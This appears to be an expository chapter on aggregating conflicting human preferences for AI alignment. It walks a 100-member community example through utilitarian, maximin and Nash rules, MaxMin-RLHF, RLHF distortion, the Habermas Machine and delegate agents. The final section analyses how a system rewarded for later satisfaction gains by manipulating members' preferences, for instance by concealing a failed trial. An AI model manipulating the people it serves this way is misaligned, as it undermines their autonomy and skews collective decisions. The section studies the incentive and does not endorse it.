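The economist John Harsanyi reached a more constructive result in 1955. He assumed that each person judges uncertain prospects by expected utility, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Whoever decides for the group does the same. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the decision-maker, and if everyone prefers one of them, the decision-maker prefers it too. Everyone also agrees on the probabilities. Harsanyi proved that the decision-maker must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

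W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

This excludes maximin. If the system may choose by lot, maximin picks G with probability 10/11 and S with probability 1/11, which gives both groups an expected 5.45. Maximin ranks this lottery above both G and S. A decision-maker who follows expected utility can never do that, because a lottery's value is an average of the values of its outcomes. The Nash product breaks the same premise, because it is zero for R and for S but positive for a coin toss between them.

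Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the premise ignores fairness. If G were not available, many people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to impose R, because each group would have a chance. Someone who holds that view can reject Harsanyi's conclusion without contradiction.

Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine how large the weights should be. Let w be the change group's total weight and 1 − w the stability group's. R has the highest sum if w is above 5/9 (about 0.556), S if w is below 5/11 (about 0.455), and G in between. Counting every member equally gives the change group a weight of 0.55, so G wins narrowly. The theorem is compatible with all three options, but it rules out a lottery with a 55% chance of R and a 45% chance of S, because both groups expect more from G.

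Bachmann and colleagues argue that people should decide such weights democratically, for example through a deliberative council with expert advice. The council would still need a rule for settling its own disagreements, and members who know which weights favour R would probably argue for those weights.

### Why comparing intensities is the weak point

G's lead over R disappears if a point for a member of the change group counts about 2.3% more than a point for a member of the stability group. If it counts about a third less, S wins. So the utilitarian choice depends on comparing points between people far more precisely than anyone knows how to.

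Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Harsanyi replied that people make such comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position. Each seems right about some cases. Most of us can tell that it is worse for one person to lose a home than for another to lose a parking space, but we cannot tell whether a stranger's disappointment is 2% greater than our own.

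A common solution is to rescale everyone's scores so that their favourite option gets 10 and their least favourite gets 0, as the running example does. This treats a member who is mildly annoyed by the present rules like one whose livelihood depends on changing them. It also makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a much harsher version of the present rules, X. The change group thinks X is as far below S as S is below R, and the stability group dislikes X as much as R. After rescaling, the scores are:

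| Option | Change group | Stability group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 0 | 550 |
| G | 8 | 5 | 665 |
| S | 5 | 10 | 725 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S now wins, although no one wants X and no one has changed their mind about the other options. X is so harsh that it makes the change group's objection to S look smaller.

A system could look for other evidence of how strongly people feel, such as the time they take to answer, which Halpern and colleagues mention. But tired or careful people can also answer slowly, and anyone who knew about the method could adjust their speed.

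### How exaggeration pays

If a system counts intensities, people can gain by misstating them. The change group can do this without claiming scores above 10. If all its members rate G at 5.9 instead of 6, G's total falls to 549.5 and R wins with 550. Each member then gets an option worth 10 to them instead of one worth 6.

The stability group could respond by rating G at 10. The change group could then rate G at 0, which would limit G's total to 450, and R would win again. When both groups exaggerate as much as the scale allows, adding up the ratings gives the same result as majority rule and loses the information about intensity that justified adding them up.

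Under maximin, a group can gain by understating how much it values an option. If the stability group claims that G is worth 4.5 to it instead of 5, the lottery gives S a higher probability. The group's true expected score rises from 5.45 to 5.65, while the change group's falls to 5.22. A larger lie can leave the stability group worse off than if it had told the truth. If it rates G at 2, G no longer looks like a good compromise, so the lottery becomes an even chance of R or S, and both groups' expected scores are only 5.

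Multiplying all of a person's scores by 1.1 doesn't change the outcome, because it raises every Nash product by the same factor. But people can gain by overstating what they could get without an agreement. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives this as one reason why a system that bargains for several parties also needs a way to keep their reports honest. If the stability group persuades the system that its fallback is worth 4 when it is really worth 0, the best lottery becomes 66% G and 34% S, which gives the stability group an expected score of 6.7 and the change group 3.96.

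Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any non-random procedure with three or more possible outcomes either lets one person dictate the outcome or sometimes rewards people for misrepresenting their preferences. The theorem does not establish how often people can gain by doing this. In a large population, people may not know enough about each other to take advantage of it, but two organised groups that know each other's size probably do.

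### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply maximin to language models. They start with what happens when developers fit a single reward model to pooled comparisons. The model learns an average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by how much of the data each group supplies. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that a group loses at least

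K × ε × (1 − η)

compared with a model that developers train for that group alone. Here η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how far its preferences stand out from those of the other groups, and K depends on the strength of the drift penalty and on technical features of the models. The minimum loss is therefore larger for small groups and for groups with unusual preferences.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It shows that a single reward cannot serve every group as well as separate models would, but not that another method of choosing one policy could. Even G gives the change group 4 points less than a system of its own would, and the stability group 5 points less.

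Their alternative first learns a reward model for each group. It uses the expectation-maximisation procedure from the previous section, except that it assigns each person wholly to the group whose model best explains her choices. The method then trains the language model to maximise

lowest group reward − β × drift

where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise it. Without the drift penalty, the ideal result for the community would be maximin's lottery of 91% G and 9% S.

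Finding the worst-off group requires comparing rewards between groups, which comparison data cannot support. Adding 100 to all of one group's learned rewards changes none of the model's predictions (see the previous section), but it would make the other group look worst off in every round. Training would then serve only that other group.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, a model from 2019, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews but did not make them short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. MaxMin-RLHF could satisfy both preferences because they are compatible, unlike the preferences for R and S.

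A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the larger group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained models' answers over the original Tulu2-7B's.

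| Training method | Win rate for group A | Win rate for group B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, group A ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have been trained on equal groups, so the middle row is the closest comparison. MaxMin-RLHF scored 1.5 points higher than that row for group A and 8 points higher for group B. In two other pairs of groups, its advantage was about 1 to 3 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so 2 points is about one answer. These 2024 results suggest that the method can help a neglected group, but they come from small models and simulated users.

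### How much average welfare comparisons can lose

A developer might give up on protecting the worst-off and aim only for a high average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether alignment methods achieve even this. They define a method's distortion as the worst case, over all possible populations, of

average utility of the best policy / average utility of the policy the method produces

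when the method has unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people may get only a third of the utility they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses according to her own version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c × (u(A) − u(B))))

The number c measures how consistently people choose what they like better. When c is 5, a person chooses an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99% of the time.

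Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (c / 2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

which is about 2.5 when c is 5. The reason is that choices understate strong preferences. Imagine many options, one of which is special. A fifth of the people value the special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The other four fifths value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. When c is 5, the minority chooses the special option 99% of the time, while the majority rejects it only 62% of the time. Overall, it wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as do all the other options. The data give no sign of which option is special, yet its average utility is 0.2 and the others' is 0.08.

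The bounds for particular methods depend on whether a limit on drift keeps the model near its starting point.

| Method | Distortion without a drift limit | Distortion with a drift limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | D |
| RLHF | At most D², and at least about c when c is large | Can grow exponentially with c |

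Nash learning searches for a policy that no rival policy can beat more than half the time, rather than calculating a score for each option. The possible rivals include the policy with the highest average utility, so the Nash policy also does reasonably well against that one.

RLHF can do much worse because it fits its scores to whichever comparisons are common. In one of Gölz and colleagues' constructions, most comparisons involve a popular option that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks two other options in the wrong order. The drift limit prevents the system from switching to the popular option, so it picks the one of the other two that almost everybody likes less. If developers choose the comparison pairs in certain ways, the distortion has no upper limit.

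These worst-case results do not show how much welfare today's systems lose. The exponential result requires training comparisons that differ greatly from the starting model's outputs. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF would do if the comparisons matched those outputs.

In the running example, if members always choose the option they prefer, Nash learning picks R, because R wins every majority contest. The best average utility is 5.55 and R's is 5.5, a ratio of 1.009. By this standard R is almost perfect, although 45 people get nothing from it. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as a minimal requirement.

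People's inconsistency can help the compromise. The choice between R and G matters slightly more to the stability group (5 points) than to the change group (4 points), so the stability group makes fewer mistakes about it. With scores rescaled from 0 to 1 and c equal to 1, G would beat R in about 50.08% of comparisons, and Nash learning would choose G. A system would need well over a million comparisons to detect such a small lead reliably.

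A system can do better if it doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to a chatbot that knows which groups its users belong to. One person may belong to several groups, such as an age group and a profession, so developers cannot simply train a separate model for each group. With enough data, the method matches the bound D for every group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group, and it needs only one comparison from each user. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

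The 100 members must all live under one set of rules, unlike coffee drinkers, who can each choose their own coffee. If the system could give each group its own rules, everyone would get a 10 and there would be no need to aggregate their preferences.

### Lotteries and proportional shares

The system could draw one member at random and adopt her favourite option, which gives R a 55% chance and S a 45% chance. A member can only lose by naming something other than her favourite. Gibbard proved in 1977 that when people report rankings of three or more options, only lotteries of this kind ensure that no one can gain by lying and never choose an option that everyone ranks below another. But the lottery prevents exaggeration only because it ignores everything except first choices, and both groups would do better under G than under the lottery, as the discussion of distributional pluralism showed.

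Nash learning uses a lottery only when majority preferences form a cycle. For the community split 40, 35 and 25 among three rankings, it would choose R with probability 50%, G with 20% and S with 30%. No option beats this mixture on average. Social choice theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery. It avoids breaking the cycle at an arbitrary point, but the draw is just as arbitrary to those who lose it.

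The Nash product offers a form of proportionality that takes compromises into account. If the rule can choose among lotteries, it guarantees members of each like-minded group an expected score of at least the group's share of the population times the score they would get from their favourite option. That is at least 5.5 for the change group and 4.5 for the stability group. To see why, suppose we divide each member's score under any given option by their expected score under the lottery with the highest product. The 100 ratios cannot add up to more than 100, because otherwise shifting some probability to that option would raise the product. If the 45 members of the stability group expected less than 4.5 each, their ratios for S alone would add up to more than 45 × 10 / 4.5 = 100, which is impossible. In the running example, the rule chooses G with certainty, and both groups get more than their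 guaranteed minimum.

Proportional policies are easier to justify when a system makes many choices, because a proportional lottery over a single decision still gives one side everything and the other nothing. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that learns a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's. A language model can then draw on all of them for its answers, so that over thousands of conversations each view appears roughly in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Similarly, a community with 20 separate rules of similar importance could let the change group decide 11 and the stability group 9.

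### When the groups expect different results

So far, the groups have disagreed about what they want but not about what will happen. In real disputes over reform, groups usually also disagree about whether it will work, which violates Harsanyi's premise that everyone accepts the same probabilities.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows the effect with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide it. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan to sharing. A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot carry out the plan, because the weight on each person's interests has to depend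 on the cake's colour.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, develop this into a method for AI systems, and Desai and colleagues test a simple agent that uses it. The method seeks a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that no alternative can improve for one party without making it worse for another. Such a policy judges each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and it updates the weights as observations arrive:

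new weight ∝ old weight × probability the party gave to what the system then observed

Suppose the system introduces G as a trial, with equal weights for the two groups. The change group gives the trial a 0.8 probability of success, and the stability group gives it 0.2. If the trial succeeds, the system multiplies each group's weight by the probability that group gave to success, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the change group and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the stability group. It then rescales these to add up to 1, so the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the trial fails, the new weights are reversed.

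For simplicity, this example assumes that the result does not change how much anyone values the options. After a success, the weighted sum for R is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, compared with 5.8 for G and 2 for S, so the system adopts R. After a failure, the sum for S is 8, so the system restores the present rules. Beforehand, each group is 80% sure that it will win and expects a score of 8. Keeping G would give them scores of only 6 and 5, so both groups have reason to accept the deal.

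At least one of them must be wrong about the odds. If the true probability of success is p, the members' total expected score is 550p + 450(1 − p), which is never more than 550, while G would give 555. The cake bet also lowers the total, since it always produces 30 and sharing produces 40. Everyone agrees to the bet only because each side expects to win at the other's expense. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, and argued that it carries less weight than agreement among people who have the same beliefs.

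The losing side may well resent the result. Its members get 0, when the compromise would have given them 5 or 6, and the confidence that made the bet attractive was misplaced. They may also think that a good forecast is no reason to give someone's values more weight. Critch concedes that giving better forecasters more weight is somewhat counterintuitive, but argues that parties who reject it miss a deal that both would prefer when they choose the policy. If a member of the stability group wanted to keep the old rules because she was attached to them, the trial's success does not reduce her loss.

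The shift can also become extreme. Suppose the system runs three trials, each group predicts every one with the same probabilities as before, and all three succeed. The change group's weight would rise to 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%. The stability group would then have almost no say in later decisions, even on matters unrelated to its forecasts. Members who joined the community after the bet would live with weights they never accepted.

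The method also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. If the change group knows of a failed trial elsewhere and doesn't disclose it, the stability group is betting without relevant information. Critch also notes that parties may misreport their beliefs to gain influence. The two groups would also have to agree before the trial on what counts as success, because neither can be expected to judge the result impartially once it decides whose values prevail.

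## Finding terms that both sides accept

The rules in the previous section chose among full reform (R), gradual reform (G) and the present rules (S), but somebody had to think of G first. With only R and S on the list, a system could only give one group everything and the other nothing, or draw lots between them. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the 2016 Brexit referendum as an example. Voters could choose only between staying in the European Union and leaving it, though an intermediate option might have had much wider support.

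Language models can draft new options based on the reasons people give for their preferences. Suppose many members of the stability group say they distrust G because it may turn into R, while many in the change group complain that G starts too slowly. A mediator could propose a reform that starts next month and lapses after three years unless the members renew it. If both groups value this new version, G+, at 7, its total is 700, compared with 555 for G and 550 for R.

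Finding G+ doesn't settle whether the community should adopt it. R still beats it by 55 votes to 45. While S is the default, the stability group has reason to refuse unless the proposal also includes something its members want more.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine is a system of language models from Google DeepMind that searches for statements a divided group can endorse. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it mostly on groups of about five people, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes.

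1. Opinions. Each participant privately writes a short paragraph, usually giving a position and the reasons for it.
2. Candidate statements. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. Predicted rankings. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses each participant's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. Vote. The system combines the predicted rankings and shows the leading candidates to the participants, who rank them themselves. The same voting rule then picks a winner.
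5. Critique. Each participant privately writes what they think of the winning statement and how to improve it.
6. Revision. The system drafts new statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the participants vote again. They finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The participants never talk to each other. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the reward model on earlier participants' rankings. They also tested the system with parts removed, and found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to people's endorsement.

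The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. Near-copies of a candidate do not change its result, as they can in a Borda count. If one candidate beats every other in majority contests, the method always picks it, so the machine would return R if the candidates were plain statements of R, G+ and S. For G+ to win, at least six of the 55 members of the change group would have to prefer it to R. The machine can find a compromise only if its drafting model writes one that attracts part of the majority.

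Designers can change the voting rule. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version that tried several rules, including maximin, which considers only the most dissatisfied participant. Maximin would choose G+, but it has the problems with comparing and misreporting scores described in the previous section.

### What the experiments found

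Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and assigning one member of each to mediate. The mediators were trained and promised a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human one 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement included the minority's view.

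This comparison used only first drafts, because the human mediators had no critique stage. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the first draft between 64% and 68% of the time. Another test checked whether they simply liked whatever came last. Some of the revised statements in that test came from a version of the machine that had not received the critiques, and participants ranked those lower.

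The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so the community's 55–45 split would count as 10 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, as if four of the 100 members had changed sides. In one set of groups, the share in full agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge, so exposure to other views doesn't explain the result. Human mediation may reduce division just as well, because groups seemed to converge similarly when they had preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's.

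To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used software that turns text into numbers and placed every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so critiques raised their influence slightly above a proportional share. However, people's own positions shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

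Most of the 5,734 participants in all the experiments came from an online research platform. The researchers repeated the test in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Endorsement was similarly high and agreement rose again. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

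Critics have questioned the system's aim more than its numerical results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views through discussion, and that Habermas himself never held that discussion should be steered towards consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, objects that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. The machine keeps participants apart, which protects them from social pressure but gives them little chance to build trust. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues concedes that nobody yet knows whether agreements reached this way will last without that trust.

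Some people may not take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join an AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the sceptics in the community of 100 belong mostly to the stability group, the deliberation would underrepresent that group even before the AI drafted a statement.

### A short list instead of a single statement

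Fish and colleagues' method, generative social choice, produces a list of k statements for n people rather than one statement that everyone can endorse. It matches each statement to an equal share of the people, n/k. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

The method guarantees balanced justified representation. If at least n/k people would all give some statement a score of θ or more, even a statement nobody has written yet, the method must match at least one of them to a statement on the list that she scores at θ or higher. A group that is large and united enough therefore cannot be ignored completely, although only one of its members is sure to benefit.

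The method uses a language model to predict how a given person would score a given statement, and to write the statement that would get the highest possible score from the least satisfied of the n/k people who like it best. The method adds this statement to the list, assigns it to those people, sets them aside, and repeats the process with everyone left.

The guarantee follows from the order in which people are matched. In any group of n/k or more people who would all give some statement a score of at least θ, someone is matched first. Until then the whole group was still waiting, so the model could have written that statement. Everyone matched to the statement it did write, including that first person, must therefore give it a score of at least θ.

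Applied to the running example, with R, G and S as the only possible statements, the method gives these lists:

| Statements on the list | People per statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | G |
| 2 | 50 | R, G |
| 3 | 33 or 34 | R, S, G |
| 5 | 20 | R, R, S, S, G |

When the list has only one statement, the method maximises the lowest score, as maximin does. When it has two, the 45 members of the stability group are too few to claim a statement, so S does not appear. In practice, the repeated entries in the last row could be different statements, since members have different reasons for wanting R or S. The three members who want to abolish the rules could claim a statement only if the list had at least 34.

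Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 US residents, reduced them to five statements, and matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements. Of the people in the new sample, 84 said that their statement represented their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is a strong result on a divisive subject, but opponents could each be given a different statement, which is easier than getting them to agree on one.

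The guarantee also assumes that the model answers both kinds of question perfectly, which no model does. The researchers checked the answers separately and found that the model predicted people's scores accurately and wrote statements that many people agreed with.

A list can mislead even when it includes every view. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up, considers a list that gives two opposing opinions equal space although one is much more common. It proposes that each opinion's share of the list match its share of the population. In the community's list, R and S would then get roughly 55% and 45% of the space.

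### Public input into a model's rules

AI companies have used similar methods to collect views on how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how they then trained a model on the proposals that had support across groups of voters, leaving out those that divided the groups. The same procedure would give the community of 100 a set of principles that both sides like, but those principles would not address whether to adopt R.

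OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, whose views the company compared with its existing Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants largely agreed with the document. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80% agreement among participants originally from more than 50 countries, and mentions new guidelines on political content. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the company adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

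An average of 80% does not show whether the remaining disagreement is scattered or comes mainly from one group that objects to the same rule for the same reason. The company also decided which objections to accept, so participants were consulted but did not have a vote. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) criticise an earlier OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to design forms of public participation. They argue that the teams shared assumptions they rarely stated, and suggest looking for alternatives outside the technology industry.

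### Agents that deliberate for people

All these methods take people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI has made mediation cheaper but has not reduced the effort of participants, who must still read, write and return as a discussion develops. One response is to give each person an AI agent that interviews them once and then takes part in discussions on their behalf.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 746 people in the United States. Participants helped divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic such as privacy. Each person tried three procedures in random order. In the first, they joined the discussion themselves. In the second, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget on its own.

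Participants liked direct discussion best and the single system least. The table shows how many standard deviations the other two procedures scored above the single system, and what share of the benefit of taking part directly the agents provided.

| Measure | Agents | Direct discussion | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each procedure | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
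| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | about 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during the procedure | 0.08 | 0.20 | about 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Anthis and colleagues report 68% and 82%. The other two percentages can be calculated from their published effects, and they make the satisfaction result look less impressive. The fairness result is stronger, because participants did not rate direct discussion significantly fairer than discussion by agents. But in the "direct discussion", one person talked with four AI agents playing invented people. Participants had not tried a discussion among humans, and they split about evenly when asked to compare one with discussion by agents.

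The agents' influence depended on their instructions and underlying model. In 5,947 simulated discussions, the researchers varied the instructions at random and measured how closely the final budget matched what each represented persona wanted. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their persona's preferences as numbers, or spoke later. Telling an agent to exaggerate its numbers helped less than telling it to state them honestly, and telling it to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Of the five models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

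A member of the stability group could therefore move the community towards S by telling her agent to be long-winded and stubborn, without offering a better argument. If everyone did the same, the advantage might disappear, but so would much of the cooperation that makes compromise possible. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation. One felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but they have not yet tested this.

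Delegating a discussion may also reduce what people learn from it, because a discussion between agents can't change the minds of people who aren't there. Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after sending an agent, a small difference.

### Minorities in AI summaries

People in a group of five can read every opinion, but thousands of participants need a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well language models write one. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans for their views on tariffs and another 1,000 how AI was changing their lives. They also asked participants whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. Eighteen models then summarised the opinions. A separate model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored how well each summary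 represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

All 18 models represented people who saw themselves as a minority less well than they represented everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. The best and worst models in the main ten-question test differed by about 0.07 in overall quality. When software instead picked out opinions with unusual content, the gaps averaged 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap, so small numbers alone don't explain the result.

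The two ways of finding minorities mostly found different people. Some participants felt alone but wrote, often hesitantly, things that many others had also written. Others made unusual arguments without knowing they were unusual, such as praising tariffs for restarting conversations about race. A summary could miss the first group because they wrote less clearly, and the second because few people shared their reasoning. The scores are approximate, since the scoring model's correlation with human judgments was only about 0.48, though this was more than twice that of the next best model.

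These results seem to conflict with the Habermas Machine's extra weight for minorities. The critique stage is the most likely explanation, because the machine weighted minorities only in proportion to their size until they had the chance to object. A single dissenter also makes up a fifth of a group of five. One of the three abolitionists in the community of 100 would have a real voice in such a group, but a summary of 100 opinions could easily omit the views of all three.

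Tessler and colleagues (2026) propose keeping groups small by dividing a large population into tables. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the resulting ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level to see where their view had dropped out.

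Using several levels can also reduce a minority's influence. Suppose the community sat at 20 random tables of five and each table simply adopted its majority's view. The stability group has 45% of the members but would win only about 40% of the tables. If the tables then formed clusters of five and each cluster adopted the view of most of its tables, the group would win about 30% of the clusters. The machine's statements blend opinions, which should reduce this loss, but the proposal still needs a test with large groups. Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing participants the machine's predictions of their rankings so they can correct mistakes.

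### Agreement on vague words

All 100 members might endorse the statement "Our rules should be fair, and we should change them with care." The statement is compatible with R, G and S, so endorsing it would bring the community no closer to a decision. A person or AI system applying it could choose any of the three and claim unanimous support.

A system that searches for statements both sides will endorse has a reason to produce vague ones. Anthis and colleagues first had their agents write policies in ordinary language on how to govern swarms of AI agents. In all 1,000 simulated discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest possible moment, and the personas they represented were easily satisfied. The researchers switched to budgets, which force a choice because more money for one priority means less for another. Fish and colleagues met a related problem when they considered letting each statement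 cover only part of a person's view. They concluded that this would fill the list with vague, inoffensive statements, so they require each one to express a whole viewpoint.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that larger groups may produce short, bland statements, but reply that the machine's statements in small groups were informative and that common ground doesn't have to mean a shared opinion. A useful statement may include both a point on which the group agrees and one on which it disagrees. For the community, the statement could be that everyone wants a vote before any change, but members disagree about whether a reform should be permanent. The agreement rules out introducing R without a vote and narrows the remaining dispute.

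Stray's maximum equal approval has the same weakness if people approve a summary because it commits nobody to anything. A practical test is to ask which options a statement excludes. If members of both groups endorse a statement that excludes R or S, they have conceded something.

### Disputes with no middle option

Some disputes have no G. Suppose the question is whether to admit outsiders at all, and both groups would value a half-measure, such as admitting them every other year, at only 1. Better wording won't raise that score. Views on Brexit did not change in the citizens' assembly, which may be a real example.

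The two sides can sometimes make a deal by adding a second issue. Suppose the community must also decide whether to keep its weekly meetings, and the groups disagree about that too. The change group values getting its way on outsiders at 9 points and getting its way on meetings at 1. The stability group's values are the reverse. If each group wins the issue it cares about more, both get 9 points, while tossing a coin over each issue would give them 5 each on average. The deal fails if both groups care most about outsiders. People's written reasons may reveal whether their priorities differ.

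Without such a deal, the two sides may still agree on how to decide. Tessler and colleagues call this meta-consensus, in which people who dislike a result still accept it as legitimate because the process was fair. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research showing that people are more willing to accept unfavourable decisions if they think the process was fair and inclusive. They would use AI to support public discussion but keep it separate from formal decisions. Members who want to preserve the present rules for their own sake may reasonably refuse to treat the matter as procedural.

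None of the experiments described here let participants make a binding decision. The Habermas Machine relies on people to write what they believe, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that regular users may learn to manipulate it. If the machine helped set the community's actual rules, a member of the stability group who could accept G+ might write that any reform was intolerable, hoping to get a statement closer to S.

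## How a system can change the preferences it represents

Some participants in the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly had different preferences at the end than at the start. Any AI system that talks to people about their preferences can change those preferences, whether or not anyone intends it.

Preference influence occurs when a system changes what the people it serves want. For example, a member of the stability group might ask the system about gradual reform (G). The system informs her if it describes how a similar reform went elsewhere and leaves the conclusion to her. It persuades her if it selects and arranges its reasons to win her over to full reform (R). It manipulates her if it gets the same result by deceiving her or exploiting a weakness, such as by concealing a failed trial or playing on her fear of being isolated. These forms overlap, because a one-sided selection of true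 facts can also mislead. A system can also influence preferences without making an argument, since the order in which it lists R, G and the present rules (S) may change some members' answers.

### Why later satisfaction rewards conversion

Developers might score the system by how satisfied the members are a year from now. With preferences as they are, G gives the best total, 555. If all 100 members wanted the same thing and got it, the total would be 1,000. The table shows the best total the system could reach after getting some members to score the options as the other group does.

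| Members converted | Best option | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | G | 555 |
| 1 from stability to change | R | 560 |
| All 45 from stability to change | R | 1,000 |
| 1 from change to stability | G | 554 |
| 10 from change to stability | S | 550 |
| 11 from change to stability | S | 560 |
| All 55 from change to stability | S | 1,000 |

The first conversion towards reform raises the total, whereas the system would have to convert 11 people in the other direction before the total rose above 555. Converting a whole group also takes less work if the group is smaller. If the effort of each conversion is equivalent to losing 9 points, converting the 45 gains 445 points and loses 405, for a net gain of 40. Converting the 55 gains the same 445 but loses 495, for a net loss of 50. The system would then gain by promoting R but not by promoting S, although nobody told it to take sides.

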